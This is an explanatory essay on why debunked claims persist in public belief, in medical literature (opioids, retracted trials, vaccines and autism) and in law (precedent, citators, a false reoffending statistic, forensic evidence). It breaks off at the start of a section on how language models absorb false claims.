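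People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues put the effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which knowing the subject didn't reliably protect people from the effect. Repetition also makes a language model more likely to retain a claim, though through a different mechanism.

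A journal publishes one retraction notice, while the discredited claim may appear in dozens of introductions, reviews and news stories. This repetition can make the claim more believable, but it doesn't always change how people act. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* suggests that the extra belief from repeated exposure to Covid-19 headlines may have been too small to change people's vaccination plans.

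Repeating a myth in order to deny it makes the myth more familiar, so some researchers advise starting a correction with the fact or leaving the myth out. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* reports four experiments that compared these formats with the traditional one, which starts with the myth. The choice of format made little difference.

### Do corrections backfire?

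Corrections may even strengthen the beliefs they are meant to weaken. *When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, made this *backfire effect* widely known. In one of their experiments, participants read a news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 US invasion. Some versions included a correction, and conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not.

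Later experiments have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 participants, and none backfired. Nyhan and Reifler have changed their view, and in their paper with Lavigne and other colleagues they report that more recent work hasn't supported the early concerns about resistance to corrections.

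Lavigne and colleagues ran an experiment in January 2021, when the election fraud claims were most heated. Half of the participants read a shortened Associated Press fact-check. Their average belief in false fraud claims was 0.20 points lower than the other half's on a four-point scale, or 0.18 standard deviations. The fact-check also made people better at telling true claims from false ones, including people who approved of Trump or were prone to conspiracy theories.

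People accept even unwelcome corrections, but a single fact-check changes most people's beliefs only slightly, and what they read next may undo the change. In the week after seeing an article that questioned the fraud claims, Trump supporters saw one that didn't question them 34% of the time, compared with 17% for Biden supporters. Lavigne and colleagues cite earlier research in which accurate news about climate change improved people's beliefs, but sceptical opinion pieces they read afterwards eliminated the gain.

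### Conversations with AI

Unlike a fact-check, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot can respond to a particular person's reasons for believing something. Rani and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%, and the reduction lasted. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

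Rani and colleagues tested whether such conversations also teach people to recognise false news on their own. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 participants judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or fake. They discussed each pair with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged it again, and then judged new pairs without help.

Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate after discussing a pair with the chatbot. But on the new pairs, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the final session than in the first, nearly all because participants failed to recognise fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant.

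The study is better evidence that people failed to learn than that the chatbot made them less accurate. Every participant used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether accuracy would have declined anyway through boredom or fatigue, which the researchers mention as a possible cause. Before the study, they also removed the 6 of 55 items that the chatbot had misjudged, so its help was more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

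A correction can succeed without teaching people to recognize other false claims, since someone who stops believing a fraudulent trial has been helped even if they believe the next one. But if people don't learn that skill, each new false claim needs its own correction, which has to reach the people who believe it.

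## Why do debunked medical claims persist?

Doctors rarely read every trial of a drug they prescribe. They rely on reviews, treatment guidelines and official advice. Parents rely on doctors, news reports and public agencies. A false claim that gets into any of these can influence people who have never seen the original paper and so have no reason to check whether a journal retracted it.

### A letter about hospital patients

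In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one opioid. They found four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about 0.03% of those who received an opioid.

These patients took opioids in hospital, where staff controlled the doses. The letter didn't cover what happened after they went home, or people who take opioids for months for chronic pain, but other authors cited it as though it did. In 2017, Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues reported in the same journal that the letter had been cited 608 times. Inverse, a science news site, reports that 439 of those citations (72%) used it as evidence that opioids are safe. Most didn't mention that the patients were in hospital, according to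 WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. Even Inverse's article about the miscitations summarises the letter as a claim about chronic pain, which Porter and Jick never mentioned.

Citations of the letter rose considerably after the opioid OxyContin went on sale in 1995 (The Washington Times, 2017). Leung and colleagues believe the miscitations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. A citation count can't show how many prescriptions the letter caused, especially since OxyContin's manufacturer was also telling doctors that addiction was rare.

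The journal never retracted the letter, and nobody has shown that its numbers were wrong. In 2017 the journal attached a warning about how others had used the letter, which Becker, in a *BMJ* editorial, calls an unprecedented step. But the false claim was in the papers that cited the letter, and readers of those papers still see no warning.

### How one false trial changes a pooled result

A *systematic review* gathers every study it can find on a question, and often includes a meta-analysis that pools their results. One common method gives each trial a weight of 1/*s*², where *s* is the trial's standard error, a measure of how imprecise its result is. The pooled result is the weighted average:

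pooled effect = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *yᵢ* is the effect in trial *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. The standard error of the pooled effect is 1/√(Σ *wᵢ*).

Suppose five trials test how far a painkiller lowers pain on a 100-point scale, compared with a placebo. All the numbers here are invented for illustration, but in the example the data are real in four trials and fabricated in trial E.

| Trial | Fall in pain score | Standard error | Weight |
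|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| E (false) | 6 | 1 | 1.00 |

The honest trials give a pooled effect of 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 2.5), so there is no good evidence that the drug works. Adding trial E raises the effect to 3.25 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.6), which makes the drug appear to work.

Trial E has as much weight as the other four trials combined because its standard error is half that of each of the others. An honest researcher would need about four times as many patients to get that precision, but someone inventing data can make up the extra patients or give them all similar responses.

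Many reviewers instead use a *random-effects* model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials and so weights them more evenly. With the standard version, trial E's weight drops from half to about a quarter of the total, and the pooled effect is 1.8 points (interval −1.2 to 4.9). This effect is no longer statistically significant, but it is still more than three times the honest estimate.

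### Boldt and the starch trials

The German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt published many trials that favoured hydroxyethyl starch, a solution doctors used to restore blood volume during surgery and in intensive care. Readers noticed that the measurements in a paper he published in 2009 varied implausibly little between patients. The journal retracted it the next year, and other journals then retracted nearly 90 more of his papers, mostly because he had no ethics approval for the research.

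In 2013 Ryan Zarychanski and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *JAMA* of 38 trials that compared starch with other fluids in critically ill patients. When they included seven of Boldt's trials, the risk of death with starch was 1.07 times the risk with other fluids (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.14), a result just consistent with no difference. After they excluded his trials, the ratio was 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17), a statistically significant increase in deaths.

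Boldt's seven trials had only 590 of the 10,880 patients, so removing them changed the estimate only slightly, but the change mattered because the original result was borderline. A few years earlier, before other researchers had finished their large trials, his work made up far more of the evidence. European authorities suspended the sale of these starch solutions in 2022, more than a decade after the first retractions.

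### How often retracted trials change the evidence

The largest study of how retracted trials affect pooled evidence is VITALITY, which Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) published in the *BMJ* as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. Of the 1,330 retracted randomised trials they examined, 312 had supplied data to meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews. Most of these reviews came out before any of their trials had been retracted, so their authors could not have known about the retractions, but 324 (38%) came out after the first retraction.

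The researchers were able to reproduce 3,902 of the meta-analyses exactly. They then removed the retracted trials and calculated each result again.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

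A smaller 2025 study, which the medical reference site GPnotebook summarises, found a change in significance in 18 of 173 meta-analyses, or about 10%.

Not all of these changes mean that a false trial had misled the reviewers, because removing even a sound trial leaves less data and a wider confidence interval, which can make a significant result insignificant. Comparing trials retracted for data problems with trials retracted for other reasons could help separate the two effects. Xu and colleagues report such a comparison, but their figures for the second group, including the confidence intervals, are identical to those for a different subgroup, so one of the two sets is probably a copying mistake.

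Meta-analyses with few trials are more vulnerable. If the painkiller example had 16 honest trials of the same size, again averaging 0.5 points, trial E would raise the pooled effect only to 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues found that the odds of the effect changing direction were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses of 10 trials as in those of 20 or more. In 5% of the meta-analyses they identified, journals had retracted every trial, so removing them left no evidence.

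In 68 reviews, removing the retracted trials substantially changed at least one result. The team found 157 guidelines and similar documents that drew on these reviews, but a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result. For example, one review used 19 trials to compare droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery. Journals have retracted 16 of those trials, and droperidol's apparent disadvantage disappears when only the other three are counted. An American guideline cites the review but doesn't use that comparison.

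More worryingly, a fertility guideline advises against a class of drugs that includes letrozole, on the grounds that they are no better than an older drug, clomiphene. In a review that the guideline drew on, removing one retracted trial out of four revealed a small but statistically significant difference in how many mature follicles the two drugs produced. That might not change the advice, since patients care about pregnancies rather than follicles, but someone would have to recheck the evidence to find out.

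### Defending a contradicted claim

Some claims persist among researchers who know about the evidence against them. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, *JAMA*, 2007) examines how this happens, with vitamin E as its main example. Two well-known observational studies in 1993 found less heart disease among people who took vitamin E, but people who choose to take vitamins may be healthier in other ways. In 2000, a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit.

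Five years later, half of the sampled articles that cited the 1993 studies were still favourable to vitamin E. Articles that also cited HOPE were much less likely to be favourable. For two other contradicted claims, that beta-carotene prevents cancer and that oestrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease, about 62% of the citing articles in 2006 were favourable.

The defenders of vitamin E and oestrogen argued that the trials were biased, or had tested the wrong patients, doses or outcomes. Such arguments can be right, since a trial of a few years in people who are already ill doesn't establish what decades of use would do for healthy people. Belief revision theory also allows this response, because it doesn't specify which belief to give up. But a determined defender can find some difference between any trial and the ideal one.

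The favourable articles on beta-carotene didn't mention the trials, even a decade after the trials were published. Nearly all the citations to the original beta-carotene and oestrogen papers were in specialist journals, so researchers in those fields may have been reading and citing one another while the contradicting evidence appeared elsewhere.

### Codeine in breast milk

A claim about harm can be particularly hard to withdraw, because dropping a warning feels riskier than keeping it. In 2006 Gideon Koren and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a newborn boy in Toronto had died with a high level of morphine in his blood. His mother had been taking codeine, which the body partly converts into morphine, and a genetic test showed that she converted it unusually fast. Koren's group concluded that the morphine had reached him through her milk. The US Food and Drug Administration issued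 a warning the next year, and in 2017 it advised women not to breastfeed while taking codeine.

Critics, including Juurlink, argued that the milk could not have contained enough morphine. At the concentration given in the report, 87 nanograms per millilitre, a newborn who drinks half a litre a day would get about 44 micrograms. Doctors treating newborns for opioid withdrawal commonly give several hundred micrograms a day.

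*The Lancet* has since retracted the report. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) links to a November 24 guest post in which Parvaz Madadi, who had studied codeine and breastfeeding with Koren, reflects on the case 20 years later. The retraction removes the best-known case behind the advice but doesn't show that codeine is safe for every infant. Some children who convert codeine quickly have died after taking it themselves when their tonsils were removed. Regulators have to decide how much of the advice the other evidence supports. Keeping a mistaken warning can also do harm, since a mother may stop breastfeeding or go without pain relief.

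### From retracted papers to public belief

Journals can retract a paper quickly when the problem is obvious. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study that found more deaths among Covid-19 patients who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. It was supposedly based on the records of 96,000 patients. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug within days. Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, then refused to let auditors see them, and three of the four authors retracted the paper 13 days after publication. Later trials found that the drug didn't prevent deaths.

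Some papers on the Covid-19 vaccines stayed in the literature for much longer. One that linked the vaccines to heart-related deaths drew criticism as soon as it appeared in August 2023. Its lead author sued unsuccessfully to stop the journal from retracting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Lawsuit fails to block retraction of paper*. Scientists called another paper misleading when it came out in 2024, but its journal did not retract it until 2026. By then it had fuelled scepticism about vaccines, Kovac reports in *Major COVID study that fueled vaccine skepticism retracted over ‘misinformation’*.

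*The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper in 1998 and did not retract it until 2010. The paper described 12 children and suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). In the years after publication, vaccination rates in England fell from about 92% to 80%. Simmons (2025) recounts in *Under RFK Jr, CDC Turns Against Scientific Consensus On Autism And Vaccines* that the paper turned out to be fraudulent and Wakefield lost his medical licence. According to Gounder in *The CDC Nominee Who Hasn’t Read the CDC Website*, more than 40 studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries have looked for a link since 1998 and found none.

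By 2010 the belief no longer depended on Wakefield's paper. Parents had heard it from campaigners, news reports and one another, and the suspected cause had changed too. Some critics blamed thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that the MMR vaccine never contained, while others blamed aluminium or the number of vaccines babies receive. Evidence against one version of the claim doesn't necessarily persuade people who believe another.

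Coincidence also helps beliefs like this persist, because babies get many vaccines at the ages when some illnesses first appear. In May 2026 the publisher Elsevier removed a paper that linked vaccination to sudden infant death. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts study tying sudden infant death syndrome to vaccinations* (2026) explains that the author had relied on VAERS, a US system that collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Anyone can file a report, and people are more likely to report a death the day after a vaccination than one six weeks later, so reports would cluster soon after vaccination even if vaccines had no effect on deaths.

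Observers say the debunked claim has nevertheless influenced state law. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma passed laws in 2026 requiring death reports for infants and children to list recent vaccinations.

### An official page changes sides

For years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told parents that research had found no link between vaccines and autism. On November 19, 2025, under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, the agency rewrote its web page *Autism and Vaccines*. It called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" and accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. A health department spokesman told Axios (2025) that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

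The old statement, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed at the top of the page as a heading, with an asterisk. According to a note at the bottom, it remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee.

In July 2026, when the administration needed Cassidy's vote for its nominee to run the CDC, the agency revised the page again. NOTUS's *Senate Committee Advances Trump’s CDC Picks After Bill Cassidy Relents* reports that the agency replaced the note about the agreement with a statement that begins "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism." But the main claim didn't change, and CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* confirms that the revised page still said "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". Cassidy backed the nominee, but Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance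 On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) quotes him telling CNN that the page would frighten some parents out of vaccinating their children.

The sentence about ruling out the possibility sets a standard that no research could meet, because a study can only show that any effect is too small for it to detect, not that the effect is exactly zero. The many large studies of MMR leave room for only a very small effect, if any. On its page, the CDC acknowledges that official reviews found strong evidence against a link with that vaccine, but then criticises the studies behind those reviews.

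The page is more accurate about some other vaccines. It correctly quotes a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But the reviewers reached that conclusion because hardly anyone had studied that vaccine separately, and a shortage of studies isn't evidence of harm.

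The page also uses results selectively. It cites a large Danish study that found no increase in neurodevelopmental disorders from aluminium in vaccines, then picks out a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born in certain years, from the supplementary material. Enough comparisons will produce a few such results by chance. In 40 independent comparisons with no real effects, about two will be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

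One study on the CDC page linked hepatitis B vaccination in the first month of life to a threefold risk of autism in boys. Its journal has since retracted it. In the May 2026 notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism*, the journal criticised the "critically small" number of autism cases, 31, and said the authors had overstated their conclusion. The authors disagreed with the retraction, and Kennedy questioned it too, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *RFK Jr. questions retraction of study linking autism and vaccines*. The CDC kept the study on the page when it revised it two months later, as NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* found.

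Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*. Another reason his department's page gives for keeping the question open is that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a role. Wakefield's paper helped create that belief, which the government now cites as a reason to investigate the claim again.

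*Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for vaccine advice, and that some are writing their own. Parents looking for an official answer can therefore find two that conflict. A language model trained on copies of the CDC page from before and after November 2025 will have learned from both versions.

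## Why do discredited claims persist in law?

False statements of fact can persist in law for decades because judges can go on repeating them from rulings that are still valid. When two rulings conflict, a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it, and a court's newer ruling usually replaces its older one. Lawyers also pay for databases that flag rulings that no longer stand. These safeguards work fairly well for rules of law but do very little about factual errors.

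### Precedent and overruling

A *precedent* is an earlier decision that courts follow in later, similar cases. Lower federal courts in the United States must follow the Supreme Court's precedents. The Supreme Court usually follows its own past decisions, but it can *overrule* one, as it did with *Roe v. Wade*. The Congressional Research Service finds it hard to predict when the Court will overrule a precedent, partly because the justices have never explained how they weigh the reasons for and against doing so.

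A court can overrule only part of an earlier decision. If the decision dealt with both a police search and a prison sentence, the court might reject the ruling on the search and leave the rest in force. Vanderbilt University's law library therefore warns students that negative treatment of a case may concern an issue they aren't using it for. They have to read the later cases to find out.

A court can also undermine a decision without saying so. *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* (Bradley and Grove, 2025) describes the history of the *Lemon* test, which the Supreme Court created in 1971 to decide when government support for religion was unconstitutional. Over the next decades, the justices attacked the test, ignored it in some cases and relied on it in others. A law professor published an article called "Lemon Is Dead" in 1993, and the Court used the test again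 that year. In 2022, the Court said that it had "long ago abandoned" *Lemon* and that an appeals court had been wrong to rely on it.

Bradley and Grove examined every fifth case from a search that returned 366 appeals court decisions discussing the *Lemon* test, and found that judges kept applying it steadily until 2022. The judges had good reason to, because the Supreme Court had told lower courts to follow a precedent that directly applies, even if later decisions seem to reject its reasoning, and to leave the overruling to the justices. So there may be no date on which *Lemon* stopped being the law, although there is a clear date for *Roe*.

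### Citators

A *citator* is a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and labels how each one treated it. The best-known American citators are Shepard's and KeyCite, on the research services Lexis and Westlaw respectively. Bloomberg Law has a third, BCite. Their editors use labels such as "overruled", "criticized" and "distinguished". "Distinguished" means that the later court found the precedent didn't fit the facts of its own case.

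In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer published a test of three citators. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), he took 73 decisions that one federal appeals court had published in January 1984 and collected 357 later citations to them that at least one citator had labelled negative. All three citators labelled only 53 of the 357 negative, and they agreed on the kind of negative treatment in only 40.

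Hellyer also read the opinions to judge which services were right. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), Shepard's missed or mislabelled 33% of the citations, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%.

These figures overstate the danger to a lawyer who only wants to know whether a case has been overruled, because most of the negative treatment was mild. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, reused 239 of Hellyer's citations to test whether language models could do the labelling. The later court had limited or distinguished the earlier case in 156 of them and invalidated it in 30. Confusing "criticized" with "questioned" probably does little harm. But some of the errors were serious. Kristina Niedringhaus, reviewing Hellyer's study on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, notes that the Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases in the sample.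 Each citator mislabelled at least one of them, and one citator mislabelled three.

Newer comparisons come mainly from companies that sell citators. LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's, compared 1,000 cases in June 2026 and found that Shepard's and KeyCite flag overruled cases at nearly identical rates. Similar rates don't show that the two services flag the same cases. Filevine, which launched a competing product in September, looked up a single case on both services. Legal Tech Monitor reports that Westlaw listed 28 negative treatments and Lexis 13, with an overlap of about 41%. That means they shared 12 of 29 treatments, so Westlaw found nearly everything Lexis did. This is weak evidence, though, because a competitor chose the case and tested only one.

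Implied overruling is harder for citators to catch because they have relied largely on one court explicitly citing another, according to *Are You Sure You're Relying on the Most Accurate Law?*, a sponsored article in the ABA Journal. If a 2005 decision contradicts one from 1985 without mentioning it, editors have no citation to label.

A case can also lose some of its support when a court later overrules a precedent it relied on, even if no court has overruled the case itself. LexisNexis (2025) now puts an orange "At Risk" signal on such cases, including in its AI research assistant. This tracks lost support for cases, much as Doyle's truth maintenance systems do for beliefs.

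### When Congress changes the law

Congress can *override* a court's interpretation of a statute by amending the statute. The old interpretation then no longer applies, just as if the Supreme Court had overruled it. Widiss (2020), in *Communication Breakdown*, explains that citators' editors flag an overruled Supreme Court decision almost immediately, but usually flag an overridden one only after a judge has written that the new statute replaced it. This takes more than four years on average, and only about 20% of overridden Supreme Court decisions ever get Westlaw's red flag.

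This difference helps show how much the flags matter. In *After the Override*, Broughman and Widiss (2017) compared overruled decisions, overridden decisions and similar decisions that nobody had rejected. For each decision, they counted positive and neutral citations, subtracted negative ones, and compared the yearly average before and after the overruling or override. They left out the year it happened and the next two, since a new statute usually doesn't apply to disputes that began earlier.

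Citations to overruled decisions fell quickly, but citations to decisions that Congress had overridden declined almost as slowly as citations to decisions nobody had rejected. Most of the overridden decisions were still widely cited as good law ten years later. Judges seem to have been unaware of the override more often than they were resisting Congress. If they had been resisting, citations should have held up best where Congress had condemned the Court's reading as wrong, but those citations fell faster than citations to decisions that Congress had merely updated. Janet Freilich's comparison of retracted articles and patents also suggests that a visible notice matters.

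Widiss also read employment cases decided after Congress broadened the legal definition of disability in 2008, because citation counts can't show which citations were mistakes. Some judges applied the old definition as if the new law didn't exist. Others mentioned the new law but still followed appeals court rulings based on the old definition. Other courts then cited some of these mistaken opinions.

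### "Frightening and high"

*McKune v. Lile* (2002) concerned a Kansas prisoner who refused to list his past sexual activities, including possible crimes he had not been charged with, for a treatment programme. The prison took away privileges and moved him to a harsher unit. The Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the justices, said that the reoffending rate of untreated sex offenders "has been estimated to be as high as 80%" and called the risk "frightening and high".

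Ellman and Ellman (2015), in *Frightening and High*, followed the figure back to its source.

| Year | Where the claim appeared | Support given for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | An article in the magazine *Psychology Today* | None |
| 1988 | A guide for prison therapists, published by the Justice Department | The 1986 article |
| 2002 | The federal government's brief in *McKune*, then Kennedy's opinion | The 1988 guide |
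| 2003 | The Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Smith v. Doe* | *McKune* |
| 2005 | The Iowa Supreme Court | *Smith v. Doe* |

The magazine article's main author was a counsellor writing about the treatment programme he ran in an Oregon prison. The article claimed that as many as 80% of untreated sex offenders commit more offences after release, but did not specify a period or whether the new offences were sex crimes. He has since repudiated the number and is "appalled" by its lasting influence, according to a *Reason* magazine article reposted by the Florida Action Committee, an advocacy group.

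The claim also became broader as courts repeated it. *McKune* gave an upper estimate for untreated offenders. *Smith v. Doe*, which allowed Alaska to put people on a public register for crimes they committed before it existed, dropped the number and applied "frightening and high" to sex offenders in general. The Iowa court wrote that "numerous authorities" had acknowledged the risk, but cited only *Smith*.

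By 2015, Ellman and Ellman could find the phrase in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs from 101 cases. In one of those opinions, the Kansas Supreme Court upheld lifetime supervision for a 25-year-old man whom a state psychologist had rated a low risk. In 2017, a lawyer defending North Carolina's ban on sex offenders using social media cited the Supreme Court's own unsupported statement as evidence, telling the Court that it had already recognised their high rate of reoffending, according to *Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court's Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders*, a *New York Times* column reposted by fji.law.

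The measured rates are much lower. Ellman and Ellman rely mainly on a 2014 analysis by Karl Hanson and colleagues, who combined 21 studies of 7,740 offenders. Of the offenders rated high-risk by a standard test, about 20% committed a new sex offence within five years of release and 32% within 15 years. For low-risk offenders, the figures were about 2.5% and 5%. In a separate Canadian study, 3.7% of released sex offenders and 3.2% of other released offenders committed a sex offence within about four and a half years.

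The studies counted only new charges or convictions, and many sex crimes go unreported, so the true rates are higher, though how much higher is uncertain. But nothing in this evidence supports 80%, and the difference between the risk groups is a good reason not to give one rate for everybody.

A court can reject part of the claim and keep the rest. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down automatic 25-year registration for certain juveniles because only 2% to 7% of juveniles reoffend. In the same passage it said adults have a "high likelihood" of reoffending. In Hanson's data, about three quarters of adults were at low or moderate risk, and the five-year reoffending rates for those two groups were 2.2% and 6.7%.

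### Why a court's facts outlive their evidence

Most facts in a lawsuit concern the parties, such as who drove through the red light. Each side presents evidence about them and questions the other side's witnesses. *Legislative facts* are general claims about the world, such as the reoffending rate, that judges use to shape a legal rule. *Non-Adjudicative Facts* (Dyk, 2023) points out that the federal rule governing which facts judges may accept without proof doesn't cover legislative facts. Justices can take them from a brief or look them up themselves, and nobody has to test them first.

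Once the Supreme Court has relied on a factual claim, lower courts cite the Court as proof that the claim is true. Larsen (2013) named this practice in *Factual Precedents* and argued against it, because the justices have no special skill in weighing studies and because facts change. All the justices debate a ruling's legal conclusion, but they may not all have checked the studies in its footnotes. Larsen thinks a lower court that finds a study convincing should cite the study itself, without giving it extra weight because the Supreme Court once cited it.

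Judges disagree about whether lower courts must accept the Supreme Court's factual findings when those findings may be wrong. Adam Steinman's Jotwell review of Larsen's article describes a dispute over whether requiring voters to show photo identification increases public confidence in elections. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that lower courts must accept the Supreme Court's findings on such questions. His colleague Richard Posner asked whether lower courts do the Court a favour by basing their own decisions on its mistake.

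Easterbrook's position has some merit, because few rulings would be secure if every lower court could reopen their factual premises. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending on the premise that such spending doesn't corrupt politicians. Montana's highest court then upheld a similar state law because it had evidence of corruption in Montana, and the Supreme Court promptly reversed that decision. Larsen responds that a fact should bind lower courts only if the Supreme Court clearly makes it part of the legal rule. Steinman doubts that even this exception is necessary, since the rule in *Citizens United* bound the Montana court whatever the facts were.

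Even a judge who doesn't feel bound by the reoffending claim may not need to check it. In *Smith*, the Court asked whether Alaska "could conclude" that sex offenders pose a substantial risk, and a legislature can reasonably conclude something false, especially when the Supreme Court has said it. Challengers do better when they can present evidence under a more demanding test. In 2016 a federal appeals court reviewed research on reoffending, questioned the "frightening and high" claim and ruled that Michigan could not apply its tougher registration rules to people with older convictions.

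Citators don't flag false factual statements in court opinions, because their labels only describe what later courts did to a decision's legal authority. Journals can correct a single wrong number, but the Supreme Court has no comparable routine for a number in an old opinion. Science has a similar gap when the original source is sound, as with Porter and Jick's letter about opioids.

### Hair and bite marks

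Courts also make a claim about the world when they accept a forensic method as reliable. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hair under a microscope. The method can exclude a suspect whose hair looks different. But the ABA Journal's *Flawed FBI hair testimony was widespread in criminal cases before 2000* notes that research had not established how often hairs from different people look the same. Nobody could therefore say how much a match meant. If one person in 100 had hair that an examiner couldn't tell from the suspect's, about 10,000 people in a city of a million would match.

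The FBI later worked with defence lawyers' groups to review its examiners' testimony. Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports that by April 2015 the review had covered 268 trials in which the testimony helped the prosecution, and had found erroneous statements in 257 (96%). Of 35 defendants sentenced to death, 33 had faced erroneous testimony, and nine of the 35 had already been executed. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) describes the types of error examiners made, which included telling jurors that a hair came from one particular person and inventing odds.

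An erroneous statement doesn't show that the defendant was innocent, or even that the hair was someone else's. A 2002 FBI study gives a better indication of the method's accuracy. It used DNA to recheck 80 hairs that examiners had matched to a person, and found that nine (11%) came from somebody else.

Bite-mark evidence has an even weaker basis. It assumes that everyone's front teeth are distinctive, that skin records their pattern accurately, and that an examiner can read the pattern. The National Academy of Sciences criticised the method in 2009, and a panel of presidential science advisers concluded in 2016 that it fell far short of scientific validity. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the data supported none of the three assumptions. The 2016 panel described a test in which 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries. They all agreed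 in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to judge if the injury was a human bite.

Judges kept admitting bite-mark evidence partly because other judges had. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court allowed bite-mark testimony while acknowledging that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. It reasoned that jurors could look at the photographs and dental models for themselves. Courts in other states cited *Marx*, then cited one another, so trial judges could soon cite a long list of decisions instead of asking for experiments. Appeals courts also tend to defer to trial judges on what evidence to allow, and many defendants can't afford an expert to challenge it.

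### The case for stability

Following old decisions has benefits even when some of them are wrong. Bradley and Grove mention predictability, consistency and the legitimacy of the courts. People also make contracts, buy property and plan their lives around existing rules. Roberts's *In Search of Lost Reliance* examines how the Supreme Court weighs that reliance when it considers overruling a precedent. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that settling a rule is usually more important than settling it correctly. That is reasonable for a convention such as which side of the road to drive on, but much less persuasive for a fact such as a reoffending rate, which stays the same whatever a court says it is.

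Criminal convictions raise a separate concern, *finality*. Witnesses die and memories fade, so a second trial after 20 years may be less accurate than the first, and victims have an interest in the case ending. These arguments are weaker when the mistake was in the science. A laboratory can test a stored hair for DNA decades later, and showing that a method never worked doesn't depend on witnesses' memories.

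Some states have changed their laws to let prisoners challenge convictions based on science that has since been discredited. Texas did so in 2013, and California followed after the case of William Richards, whom a jury convicted in 1997 of murdering his wife. A dentist had testified that a mark on her hand was consistent with Richards's unusual teeth, but later withdrew that opinion. In 2012 the California Supreme Court refused, by four votes to three, to overturn the conviction, because an expert's change of mind didn't make the original testimony "false evidence" under state law. Two years later the legislature expanded the definition to include opinions that the expert has repudiated or that later science has undermined. The same court overturned the conviction in 2016, after Richards had spent more than 20 years in custody.

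## How does a model absorb a false claim, and why does the correction not cancel it?

Authors who cite a retracted trial and judges who repeat a false statistic produce text that language models can learn from. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, learning a falsehood that people often repeat improves a model's predictions.

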